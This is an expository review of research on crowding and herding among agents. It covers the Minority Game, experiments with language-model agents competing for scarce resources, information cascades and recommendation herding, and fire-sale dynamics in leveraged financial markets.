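A server can protect itself by refusing excess requests, but agents must still compete for the places it has. Researchers have studied this competition in simple games where an agent does well only by choosing differently from most of the others. In the one experiment that directly measured a stronger model's advantage, the advantage was small, and it disappeared when two or more agents used the model.

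### The Minority Game

Challet and Zhang's *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* describes the Minority Game, in which an odd number of players choose side A or B at the same time, and everyone on the smaller side wins a point. With 101 players, at most 50 can win a round. If 100 choose A, only the player who chose B wins.

Players know only which side won each of the last m rounds, where m is the length of their memory. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible history. With a memory of three rounds, there are eight possible histories and so 256 possible tables. Each player receives a few tables at random, keeps track of how often each would have won, and follows the one with the best record. The players differ because they hold different tables, much as the visitors to Arthur's bar used different forecasting rules.

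Researchers measure how well the players spread out by the volatility, σ²/N, where N is the number of players and σ² is the variance of the total when each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1. The volatility is 1 if all players flip their own coins. More generally, if each player chooses the two sides equally often, it is 1 + (N − 1)ρ, the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance of demand. High volatility means the losing side is often much larger than it needs to be.

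Moro explains in *The Minority Game* that volatility in simulations depends on the ratio 2^m/N, where m is the number of past rounds players remember, 2^m is the number of possible histories, and N is the number of players. According to *Self-organization, resources and strategies in a minority game*, players do worse than if they chose by coin flip when this ratio is below about 0.2, and do best when it is about 0.34. For 101 players, a memory of two rounds gives a ratio of 0.04 and large swings, while a memory of five rounds gives 0.32, close to the best value. The volatility is then below 1, so the players' choices are slightly negatively correlated even though nobody coordinates them. With much longer memories, the volatility rises back towards 1.

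### Crowds and opposing crowds

Johnson, Hart and Hui explain this pattern in *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market* by counting how many players follow each table. Players who follow the same table form a crowd, because they always choose the same side. Players who follow the opposite table always choose the other side and cancel part of the crowd's effect. If 30 players follow one table and 25 follow its opposite, together they move the total only as much as a crowd of five.

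With a memory of two rounds, only eight tables differ substantially from each other. If each of the 101 players holds two of them, Johnson and colleagues' formula implies that about 24 players follow the table with the best record and fewer than two follow its opposite. Almost everyone who holds the worst table also holds a better one, so almost no one offsets the crowd. With a medium memory there are many more tables, and some players hold only poor ones, which lead them to choose against the crowd and so steady the total. With a very long memory, hardly any two players share a table, so they act independently.

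The population therefore benefits from players who are stuck with poor strategies. Challet and Zhang found that players with more strategies to choose from tended to win less often. They attributed this to frequent switching, but the loss of opposing crowds would have the same effect.

Memory is the closest thing to capability in this game. When Challet and Zhang mixed players with memories of one to ten rounds, those with longer memories won more often, although the benefit levelled off at about six rounds. They then repeatedly replaced the worst player with a clone of the best. If each clone received one new table, the swings shrank over time. If the clones were exact, the population eventually consisted of copies of one player, which had done well partly because the others were different, and the result was "tremendous waste".

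### Language models at the bar

Mori and Johnson gave groups of three or four language-model agents a version of the bar game with one or two places. Each round, every agent decided whether to go, knowing the number of players, the capacity and recent attendance. An agent gained a point if it went when there was room or stayed away when there was not. Otherwise it lost a point. The 43 runs lasted between 30 and 100 rounds.

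With four agents and two places, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds. The smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8 percent. Four agents that each flipped a coin would overload it in 31.25 percent.

Coin flips are a demanding benchmark because the scoring encourages agents to go more than half the time. If four agents randomise independently, each using the odds that are best for itself given what the others do, each goes in about 65 percent of rounds and together they overload the resource in 57 percent. The smaller models did about as well as these agents would, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the highest-scoring choices can differ from the safest ones.

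They also warn that model size may not explain the gap between 72.5 and 53.8 percent. Their runs also varied the agents' personality instructions and the method of adding randomness, and they report no confidence intervals. The instructions alone had a large effect. In groups of three larger models competing for one place, agents told to be cautious overloaded it in 25 percent of rounds, compared with 89 percent for agents told to be optimistic and 70 percent for agents told to do the opposite of most people. A slightly different mix of personalities could therefore account for the whole gap between larger and smaller models.

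The three optimistic agents' choices were almost uncorrelated, so it is also unclear whether correlated choices caused the overloads, as Mori and Johnson suggest they did. Three independent agents that each went in 80 percent of rounds would overload a single place 90 percent of the time. A similar difference in how often agents went would be enough to explain the overload rates in the groups of four. Independent agents would match the smaller models' overload rate if each went in 64 percent of rounds, and the larger models' rate if each went in 74 percent.

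The 72.5 percent overload rate is also hard to reconcile with another result, if both describe the same runs. With two places, an overload requires at least three of the four agents to go, so at that rate the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. But Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with larger models in a behavioural group whose members did so in only 21 percent of rounds on average. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), which varies model diversity and scarcity, cites the comparison as confirmation that more capable models do worse, but the original experiment is too weak to support that.

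In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) found much milder crowding. They placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. At each of 1,000 steps, each agent could move one square, send a message to others nearby and update a short memory. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside. The prompt did not mention this limit or tell the agents to visit the bar, and only agents inside learned whether it was crowded.

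In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the limit, even though the agents responded to crowding. Those inside chose to stay put 76 percent of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42 percent when it was crowded. Agents that had been inside longer were less likely to leave. When the researchers replaced the bar with a library, the agents no longer gathered in groups before going in, so their behaviour depended partly on what the model associated with bars.

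Copies of one model can therefore avoid all crowding into the same place, at least when they have different positions and memories and can leave gradually. In the ordinary bar game, by contrast, all players commit at the same moment and can't leave after seeing the crowd. Takata and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and leave open whether a larger model would do better.

### When a stronger model stops being an advantage

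*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) studies how much a strong model gains while most of its competitors use a weaker one. This matters to users, who can't learn it from a comparison of all-strong and all-weak populations. The study mixes strong and weak agents in the Minority Game and varies the share of stronger agents, f.

Their calculation starts with weaker agents that lean slightly towards one side after a given history. Each takes the favoured side with probability 1/2 + ε, so ε measures how far the weaker agents' choices are predictable. A stronger agent notices this and takes the opposite side with probability q, which measures its reliability. Counting the favoured side as +1 and the other as −1, a weaker agent adds 2ε to the total on average and a stronger agent subtracts 2q − 1. The average total per agent is:

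2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f

While this is positive, the side that most weaker agents favour is the larger one, so the stronger agents win by opposing them. As f rises, the stronger agents fill up the other side. The two sides are equal when the expression is zero, which gives the threshold share:

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

For example, if ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 25 percent. Of 100 agents, on average the 75 weaker ones split 45 to 30 between the two sides and the 25 stronger ones split 5 to 20, which puts 50 on each side. If more than 25 agents are stronger, the side they prefer becomes the crowded one.

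A more reliable model reaches this point sooner. Raising q from 0.8 to 1 lowers the threshold from 25 to 17 percent, because each agent pushes harder in the same direction. If the agents keep following the same rule, the loss beyond the threshold also grows with q.

The stronger agents could avoid that loss by dividing more evenly between the sides. Suppose the same population has 40 stronger agents and 60 weaker ones, and the weaker ones split 36 to 24. If all the stronger agents follow their usual rule, 32 of them join the side with 24, which becomes a majority of 56 and loses. If only 25 joined, that side would have 49 agents and win, so most of the stronger agents would still gain. Chong and colleagues call the first outcome herding and the second sharing. As more agents use the stronger model, its advantage shrinks but stays positive under sharing, and turns into a loss under herding.

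Once the agents have split this way, none of them can gain by switching alone. But as with the two servers, a particular copy has no basis for choosing one side over the other.

### The pilot with 11 agents

Chong and colleagues tested the calculation with 11 agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. Agents saw the winning sides of the last three rounds, along with their own choices and scores, but did not know which models the others used. Each agent won or lost one point per round. Every run had 100 rounds, and the researchers analysed the last 50.

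The table gives the average points per round. The differences come from unrounded figures.

| Pro agents out of 11 | Pro average | Flash-Lite average | Pro's advantage | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 | – | 3 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 | 3 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 | 3 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 | 3 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 | 2 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – | – | 2 |

All the averages are negative because more agents lose than win in every round. Eleven agents flipping coins would average −0.25, and a perfect division would give −0.09. Flash-Lite on its own did about as well as coin flips, while Pro on its own did considerably worse.

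A single Pro agent did slightly better than the Flash-Lite agents, though it still lost points on average. With two or three Pro agents the advantage was gone, and when six of the 11 agents were Pro, they did much worse than the Flash-Lite agents. The researchers estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737 from the populations with no Pro agents and with one. These values give a threshold of 14 percent, or between one and two agents out of 11, which matches where the advantage disappeared.

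The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers calculate that, with so few rounds, the predicted threshold could easily have been anywhere from 7 to 25 percent. The advantage of +0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so it may be due to chance. No population had four or five Pro agents, so the loss could begin anywhere between three and six.

The loss with six Pro agents is larger and fits herding, which predicts an advantage of −0.30, much better than sharing, which predicts +0.36. The average correlation between two Pro agents' choices was 0.25, compared with 0.02 between Flash-Lite agents. The loss does not show that Pro had worked out what the weaker agents would do, because Chong and colleagues calculated an advantage of −0.28 for Pro agents that shared a rule ignoring the others entirely. Six agents that all choose the same side are always a majority of the 11, so they lose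 whatever rule they share.

The two explanations differ most when there is only one Pro agent. A rule that ignores the other agents would give it an advantage of 0.01, compared with 0.10 for a rule that exploits their habits. The measured advantage is closer to 0.10 but too uncertain to decide between the explanations. Pro's choices opposed the Flash-Lite agents' tendency in 54 percent of cases, which is also between the 50 percent expected from the first rule and the 60 percent expected from the second.

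The researchers also gave every agent a private random number each round, to see whether less correlation would restore the stronger model's advantage. The correlation between Pro agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two Pro agents and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but hardly changed with three. The stronger model still did not regain its advantage. A single Pro agent's advantage went from +0.11 to −0.04, and six Pro agents still did worse than the Flash-Lite agents, by 0.24 in the only run.

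This is a poor test of private randomness, because the agents mostly did not use the numbers to choose. Pro's choices matched 58 percent of the time with the rule "pick A if the number is below one half", compared with 50 percent by chance. Flash-Lite mentioned the number in 88 percent of its explanations, but its choices matched the rule only 52 percent of the time.

The calculation also suggests that a fixed amount of randomness would be the wrong remedy. A lone stronger agent loses part of its advantage whenever it chooses at random, while a large group must often choose at random to avoid crowding. In the example with ε at 0.1 and q at 0.8, the stronger agents would need to randomise more than half of their choices when their share is 40 percent, and more than 90 percent when it is 80 percent, at which point the stronger model's judgement would affect very few of its choices.

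### Overuse that independent choices would not prevent

Agents in the Minority Game do badly because they fail to spread out. In the fishery simulations described earlier, the agents caught more fish than the stock could replace, so spreading out would not have helped. Two experiments from 2026 examine this kind of overuse in more detail.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model each manage a household's electricity. Each household had spare energy by day and needed more at night, when it could draw on a shared reserve. The reserve refilled fastest when half full and not at all when empty. The researchers instructed each agent to keep its own household supplied throughout the run, and warned that drawing heavily on the reserve could reduce what was available later.

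The four households needed a total of 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve per round. When the reserve could refill by at least that much, groups of GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all kept it at a healthy level. When it could refill by at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. During the first 12 rounds, the agents requested between 1.04 and 1.48 times the maximum refill, depending on the model. Most of the harm came in the last 12 rounds, when households bought more than 93 percent of the energy they had to get from the ordinary grid instead.

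To save the reserve, the four households had to reduce their net use of it, for instance by switching off appliances that could wait or by contributing more of their daytime surplus. The researchers calculated that a common plan of this kind could sustain the reserve. Taking turns would not have been enough, because four households that each need 2.75 kilowatt-hours use 11 in total, whatever the order.

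Self-interest alone does not explain the failure either. In a second calculation, each household cared only about its own supply. The reserve still lasted if households valued each future round at 95 percent of the one before it, but ran down at 90 percent. The language models' results resembled those calculated for households that cared less about the future. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues caution that poor planning or a poor understanding of how the reserve refilled could produce the same result.

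Willis and colleagues show more directly how incentives can spread overuse. They simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. The models had written their strategies in advance, and users tended to copy the choices of others who earned more. In one game, each player could contribute one unit to a pool, which was doubled and divided equally among the group. A contributor gets back half of its own unit in a group of four but only 3 percent of it in a group of 64, so a player gains much more by holding back in the larger group.

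When the simulated groups had four members, 40 percent of users in that game still chose strategies meant to benefit the group, and the population achieved 65 percent of the possible range of welfare. In groups of 64, only 11 percent chose such strategies, and welfare fell to 4 percent of that range. Large groups also did badly in a game about a renewable resource and in one about preventing a disaster.

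The disaster game combines both problems. The group avoids the disaster if at least half of its members contribute, and any further contributions are wasted. Too few agents contributed under selfish strategies, but too many did when nearly all of them used a strategy meant to help the group, because nothing determined which half should contribute.

As with the web crawlers, making agents' choices more independent helps only if average demand is within capacity. The optimistic agents at the bar went too often, so they would have needed a reason or an instruction to go less often.

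### The evidence on capability

The pilot supports the conclusion that copies of a stronger model can lose its advantage by following the same strategy, but it does not show that being stronger caused the loss. Pro differs from Flash-Lite in more than capability, and its choices were much more predictable. A weak model with equally predictable choices could do just as badly. Chong and colleagues suggest testing this with the same number of copies of a mid-level model.

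Their populations of 11 identical agents come closest to a fair comparison, because both models had the same number of copies and the same prompt. Pro averaged −0.40 and Flash-Lite averaged −0.26, which suggests that copies of the stronger model coordinated less well with each other. But this result comes from five runs and one pair of models from one company.

Changing how much a single model reasons avoids some of these problems. The results are mixed, and whether more reasoning helps the group depends on the model. In the energy experiment with the scarcest supply, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far the reserve fell, on average, below the level at which it refilled fastest. With more reasoning, this shortfall dropped from 46 to 10 percent for Gemini but did not improve for GPT or Grok. In the two-road game, reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini escape the congestion trap but led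 GPT-6 Luna into it.

Willis and colleagues found no consistent winner among three small models either. In the game where contributions are doubled, Gemini's strategies gave good results even when every agent had instructions to be selfish. In the renewable-resource game, groups of 64 agents using Gemini's strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare even when every strategy was meant to help the group, while Claude's and GPT's strategies did well.

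Other evidence gives some reason to expect stronger models to crowd together, including the finding by Ross and colleagues that more capable models trade more alike. But no experiment with these games has yet isolated capability as the cause. Such an experiment would need several models at each level of capability, with the same prompts and number of copies, and enough runs to separate a real difference from chance. It would also need to measure both how often agents use the resource and how correlated their choices are, because a stronger model could cause more overloads just by using the resource more often.

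## Herding by copying earlier choices

Players in the Minority Game choose simultaneously, but when agents choose in sequence and can see earlier choices, they can also herd by copying. Copying differs from reacting alike to a status page because each copying agent's choice depends on what earlier agents chose. The outcome can therefore depend on chance events near the start.

### How a cascade starts

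Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that sensible people can copy each other and ignore their own information. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

Suppose agents choose in turn between two software packages, A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. Each agent runs a private test that identifies the better package 70 percent of the time. Each agent also sees which packages earlier agents chose, but not their test results. The number of agents using a package does not affect how well it works.

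The first agent follows its test. The second agent makes the same choice if its own test agrees with that choice. If its test disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, so the agent flips a coin.

Now suppose the first two agents both choose A, but the third agent's test favours B. The first choice shows that the first test favoured A. The second choice is weaker evidence, because it may have come from a coin flip. The second agent picks A with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 if A is better, and 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 if B is better. The probability of everything the third agent has seen, including its own test, is therefore:

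if A is better: 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.179

if B is better: 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.137

This gives A a 57 percent probability of being the better package, so the third agent should choose A despite its test. It would have chosen A whatever the test showed, so its choice gives the fourth agent no new information. The fourth agent is in the same position and also chooses A, as does every agent after it, in what is called an information cascade.

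After two agents, the chance of a cascade on the better package is 59.5 percent and the chance of one on the worse package is 19.5 percent. In the remaining 21 percent of cases the evidence is balanced, and the next two agents start afresh. By the tenth agent, a cascade has almost certainly begun. If p is the accuracy of each test, the probability that the group settles on the better package is:

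p(1 + p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

When each test is right 70 percent of the time (p = 0.7), 75 percent of groups settle on the right package and the rest lock onto the wrong one. Even when tests are right 90 percent of the time, 6 percent of groups lock onto the wrong package.

A thousand agents in a cascade therefore do little better than one agent with one test. A majority vote of three agents that couldn't see each other's choices would be right 78 percent of the time, and a vote of 101 such agents would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. The cascade wastes nearly all the later tests because agents see only each other's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if agents could see every test result, a long enough run favouring B would change the group's behaviour.

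Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. In the example, the choices visible to the thousandth agent still imply only a 75 percent chance that A is better. If that agent's own test were 80 percent accurate and favoured B, the agent should choose B, even if all 999 earlier agents chose A.

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) proved in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* that a sequence of language-model agents will also form a cascade. In their design, however, the language model only interprets text, and a separate program weighs the evidence and chooses. The proof therefore does not show what a language model would do if it made the choice itself. To delay herding, the paper proposes that agents reveal their own observations for a time before they start to follow each other, although this sacrifices some privacy.

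### Songs with visible recommendation counts

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had language models make the choices in an adaptation of Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets. Some participants could see how often others in their market had downloaded each song. Running the same market several times showed how much a song's success depended on chance.

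Hashemi and colleagues used 48 newly generated songs, so that no model could have learned about their popularity in training. Each population consisted of copies of one model, given different ages, countries and musical tastes. An agent saw all the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. In some markets, or "worlds", it also saw how many recommendations each song had already received.

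| Condition | Worlds per model | Agents per world | Recommendation counts | Order of titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Hidden | Random |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Visible | Random |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Visible | Most recommended first |

Across the 13 models, there were 168,480 agents. Every world started with no recommendations, and agents acted one at a time without exchanging messages. A high recommendation count could help a song in two ways, by making agents more likely to read its lyrics and then more likely to recommend it.

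The researchers treated a song's share of recommendations in the independent world as its intrinsic appeal to that model. To measure how far visible counts moved a population away from these shares, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all songs of p × log(p/q)

Here p is the song's share in a world with counts and q is its share in the independent world. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical, and 0.37 if two songs split the recommendations evenly without counts and 90:10 with them.

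They measured unpredictability as the average gap between a song's share of recommendations in one world and its share in another, taken over all songs and all pairs of the eight worlds in each condition. If a song received 10 percent of recommendations in one world and 2 percent in another, the gap was 8 percentage points. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs receive equal shares and approaches 1 as one song's share nears 100 percent.

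Visible counts increased divergence and unpredictability in all 13 models. Inequality rose in all 13 under strong influence and in 12 under weak influence. Average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The eight models that did not reason before answering were more than twice as unpredictable as people. The five reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than people on average, and under strong influence GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

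Early choices had a lasting effect. For every model under strong influence, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its intrinsic appeal did, and the same was true of people. Under weak influence, this was true of 12 models but not of people.

People also corrected early distortions in the rankings more reliably than the language models did. The researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared the song ranking in each half with the independent ranking. Among people, the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence, and it improved in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the language models, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others moved away, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Good songs still tended to do better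 than bad ones in every population, and a longer experiment might have shown more correction.

The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People could also sample as many songs as they liked, while the agents read only four. When the researchers let agents read 12, divergence and unpredictability fell, although the main patterns remained. The comparison may also understate how much more the agents herded than people did. In the human version of strong influence, people strongly favoured songs near the top of the list, so some of their apparent herding may have come from the order of the titles. Most of the models showed almost no such preference.

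In the song experiment, models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less, with a correlation of −0.85 between score and divergence under strong influence. Reasoning models had most of the high scores, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of general capability. In the Minority Game pilot, by contrast, the stronger model did worse in larger groups.

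*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite trend among agents that judge an application in turn. Small models agreed with each other about 90 percent of the time and corrected 20 percent of errors. Models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9 percent of the time and corrected almost none. High agreement alone is weak evidence of copying, because instances of the same model might reach the same judgment without seeing each other's answers.

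### Traders that ignored the crowd

The Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) found much less herding. Hansen and Lee repeated a laboratory trading game that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but used four language models instead: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

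An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader has a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Traders act in turn and can see earlier trades. Each one states in advance what it would do with a good signal and with a bad one, so the researchers can tell whether the signal affects its choice.

Whether traders benefit from copying earlier trades depends on how the price adjusts. In one version of the game, the price adjusts fully after every trade, so it already reflects what earlier trades reveal, and traders do best by following their own signals. In another version, the price moves slowly because the pricing rule is based on only a 15 percent chance that anything has changed the asset's value. After several purchases, the asset can then be worth buying even for a trader whose own signal is unfavorable.

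The table shows the percentage of decisions of each kind. The figures come from an updated version, Hansen and Lee (2026), which uses simulation to estimate how often the professionals herded.

| Decision | Professionals, full price adjustment | Models, full price adjustment | Professionals, slow price | Models, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal, good or bad | 46 | 61 | 51 | 97 |
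| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 20 | 29 | 20 | 3 |
| Trade with the crowd whatever the signal | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Trade against the crowd whatever the signal | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 21 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The models relied on their private information more than the professionals did and never followed the crowd. They avoided herding because they mostly ignored earlier trades, even when those trades contained useful information, rather than because they judged when herding was unwise.

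In one case with the slow price, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it would sell. Its calculation left out the earlier trades, which raised the asset's expected value to 83 even for a trader with a bad signal, so Claude should have bought.

Hansen and Lee (2025) also tested a version with a fixed price, which makes the game very similar to the choice between software packages. The models followed their own signals in more than 99 percent of decisions, although following the crowd would have been better in about a third of them.

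This behaviour changed when the researchers told the models when herding would be profitable. The models then herded in 47 percent of decisions with the slow price, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. They still missed many opportunities, since herding would have been profitable in 82 percent of decisions.

The labels on the signals also affected the models' decisions. The models behaved much as before when green meant good news and red meant bad, but when the colours were reversed, a quarter of all decisions were errors: buying on bad news or selling on good. Claude 3.5 made this mistake every time and Llama 3 began to follow the crowd in some rounds, while Claude 3.7 was hardly affected.

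Outside the laboratory, agents that ignored each other's trades could still all buy at once if they read the same news.

### Why the two experiments disagree

One likely reason is that the traders had better information of their own. They had a signal with a stated accuracy and could use it to calculate what the asset was worth. The agents choosing songs had only titles to go on at first, and the recommendation counts were the only numbers that distinguished one song from another. They were also asked to recommend songs to other people, so they could reasonably have treated popularity as evidence of what people like.

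*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gives some support to this explanation. Nine models each received one private clue and the opinions of one to three advisers, then chose between two answers. The study estimated how much weight the models gave each piece of evidence, where 1 is the correct weight.

| Task | Accuracy of each clue or adviser | Weight on own clue | Weight on each adviser |
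|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Medical diagnosis | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Legal case | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 |

The models gave other opinions too much weight when all the evidence was poor. But each level of accuracy was paired with a different subject, so something about legal cases could also explain the difference. Whether the advisers were human or AI had no effect.

Accuracy cannot fully explain the difference between the two tasks. In the investment task, two advisers who agreed had a combined weight of 1.42, enough to outweigh the model's own clue. Signals in the trading game were also right 70 percent of the time, yet models ignored much longer runs of trades. The advisers' opinions came with a stated accuracy, whereas traders had to infer other traders' signals from their purchases. Models may therefore use others' choices more readily when the prompt presents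 them as evidence, whether as opinions with a known accuracy or as a count of recommendations.

A price that rises as others buy normally discourages copying, but the models also ignored the crowd when the price was fixed, so price alone cannot explain why they did not herd. Short trading sessions do not explain it either, because the models still did not herd when sessions with the slow price were extended from 8 to 20 rounds. The experiments also differed in the models they used, and none varied just one of these factors. A direct test could give the song-choosing agents a private rating of known accuracy and see whether they still followed the counts.

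### How much each agent reads

In many systems, agents see the choices of only some of the others. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied simulated social networks in which each agent decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. How far a post spread depended on both the network and the post. The researchers could predict the spread from a single agent's responses, but only if they had measured how those responses changed with the number of followed accounts that had shared the post. Predictions that used only the fraction of followed accounts that had shared it were less accurate, especially in networks where some agents followed many more accounts than others.

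Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, examined how the number of peers an agent reads affects whether a group herds or combines its members' knowledge. Each possible source has a score, s, which is higher if the agent hears from it often and if it is prominent in the network. The weight that the agent gives to a source is:

weight = s^(1/β) / (sum of s^(1/β) over all sources)

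The number β is the width of the agent's attention. If three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the top source receives 81 percent of the weight when β is 0.3, 50 percent when it is 1, and 39 percent when it is 3. In the experiments, software showed the agent the smallest set of peers that together had 90 percent of the weight. A smaller β therefore meant fewer messages in the prompt, mostly from prominent agents.

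For a simplified model of how agents update their beliefs, Liu and colleagues proved that the effective number of independent agents cannot exceed eight, however large the group, if attention is narrow enough and one source dominates. Wide attention removes this limit only if agents have similar numbers of contacts. For example, if 99 agents each communicate only with one central agent, the paper's formula gives an effective number of about four even with the widest attention.

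The researchers tested the idea with copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. In HiddenBench, 24 agents each held a different clue to a problem, and the researchers placed a confident agent with the wrong answer at the centre of the network. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. In Werewolf, a game in which 16 players try to identify a hidden enemy, it raised accuracy by 61 points. When the researchers removed the misleading agent, the groups with narrow attention no longer collapsed.

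The harm came from many agents reading the same misleading source, not from reading few messages in itself. In a simpler test where agents estimated a number, those that read few messages had an average error of about 42 when prominent sources received extra weight and 5.5 when they did not. If the central agent had been right, reading few messages would presumably have helped.

More context would not necessarily have helped the agents choosing songs, who already saw a summary of everyone's recommendations. Another message in HiddenBench could contain a clue that the reader did not have, but another recommendation for a song might only reflect the count seen by the agent who made it. Similarly, in the cascade model, a test result provides new information, while an agent's choice might only reflect earlier choices.

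Liu and colleagues also tried to stop one agent from dominating while keeping attention narrow. Their method reduces a source's weight whenever it has received more than the average share of the group's attention. Over several rounds of discussion, this raised accuracy with narrow attention from 10 to 61 percent in HiddenBench, but only from 5 to 18 percent in Werewolf, where the discussions were shorter. The reduction does not depend on whether the source is right, so it would also reduce the influence of a well-informed leader.

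## Synchronised trading in financial markets

Traders that ignore each other's choices can still sell together, because each sale lowers the asset's price, and a lower price can force other holders to sell. Similar sell-offs happened among hedge funds and trading programs long before language models could trade. Two simulations from 2026 test whether AI agents could make them worse.

### How selling forces more selling

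Many funds borrow to buy more shares than their own capital would allow, and their lenders limit how much they can borrow. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $400 million to buy $500 million of shares, and its lender lets it hold at most five times its own capital. If the shares fall by 2 percent, the fund loses $10 million. Its remaining $90 million supports only $450 million of shares, but it still holds $490 million, so it must sell $40 million of shares, four times its loss.

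Now suppose that selling $400 million of these shares lowers their price by 1 percent. If no other fund of this kind holds them, the forced sale lowers the price by 0.1 percent, and the selling dies out after a total fall of about 2.1 percent. If ten such funds hold the same shares, they sell $400 million between them and the price falls by another 1 percent. That fall forces them to sell about $200 million more, which lowers the price by another 0.5 percent, and so on. The total fall approaches 4 percent.

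Saurabh Kohli gives the general rule for a market in which sales move the price in proportion to their size:

total fall = initial fall / (1 − κ)

Here κ is the further fall, in percent, that forced selling adds for each 1 percent drop in price. With ten funds κ is 0.5, so the total fall is twice the initial one. At 0.8 the total would be five times the initial fall. With 20 funds κ reaches 1 and the formula no longer gives a finite answer. The selling then continues until buyers arrive, the exchange stops trading or the funds have nothing left to sell.

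Funds that don't borrow can also be part of this loop. Some investors try to keep the daily swings in their portfolios steady, so they hold fewer shares when prices become more volatile. A sudden fall raises volatility, and investors who measure it in the same way all get the signal to sell on the same day. In October 1987, when American shares lost more than a fifth of their value in one day, investors held $60 to 90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, a strategy that used formulas to sell as prices fell.

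A fund that leaves a falling market hurts the funds that stay by pushing prices down further, whereas a driver who leaves a crowded road shortens the trip for the others. Low prices normally attract buyers, so the loop of selling and falling prices also requires potential buyers to be slow, frightened or short of money.

### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by statistical rules lost large sums. They bought shares that their models rated as cheap and sold short those rated as expensive, meaning they borrowed those shares and sold them in the hope of buying them back for less. Holding both kinds of position was supposed to protect the funds from movements of the whole market.

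The funds did not publish their trades, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and sold short those that had done best. The strategy lost 1.16 percent on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83 percent on Wednesday and 2.86 percent on Thursday, then gained 5.92 percent on Friday. A fund that borrowed enough to multiply these returns by four, which Khandani and Lo considered realistic, would have lost more than a quarter of its capital over the first three days. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose on Tuesday and Wednesday.

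Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases raised the prices of shares that they had sold short. Those funds lost money on both sides and cut their positions, which moved prices further in the same directions. In a later paper based on transaction records, Khandani and Lo found signs of a brief episode of this kind on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. They also inferred that market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time, began to pull back on 8 August.

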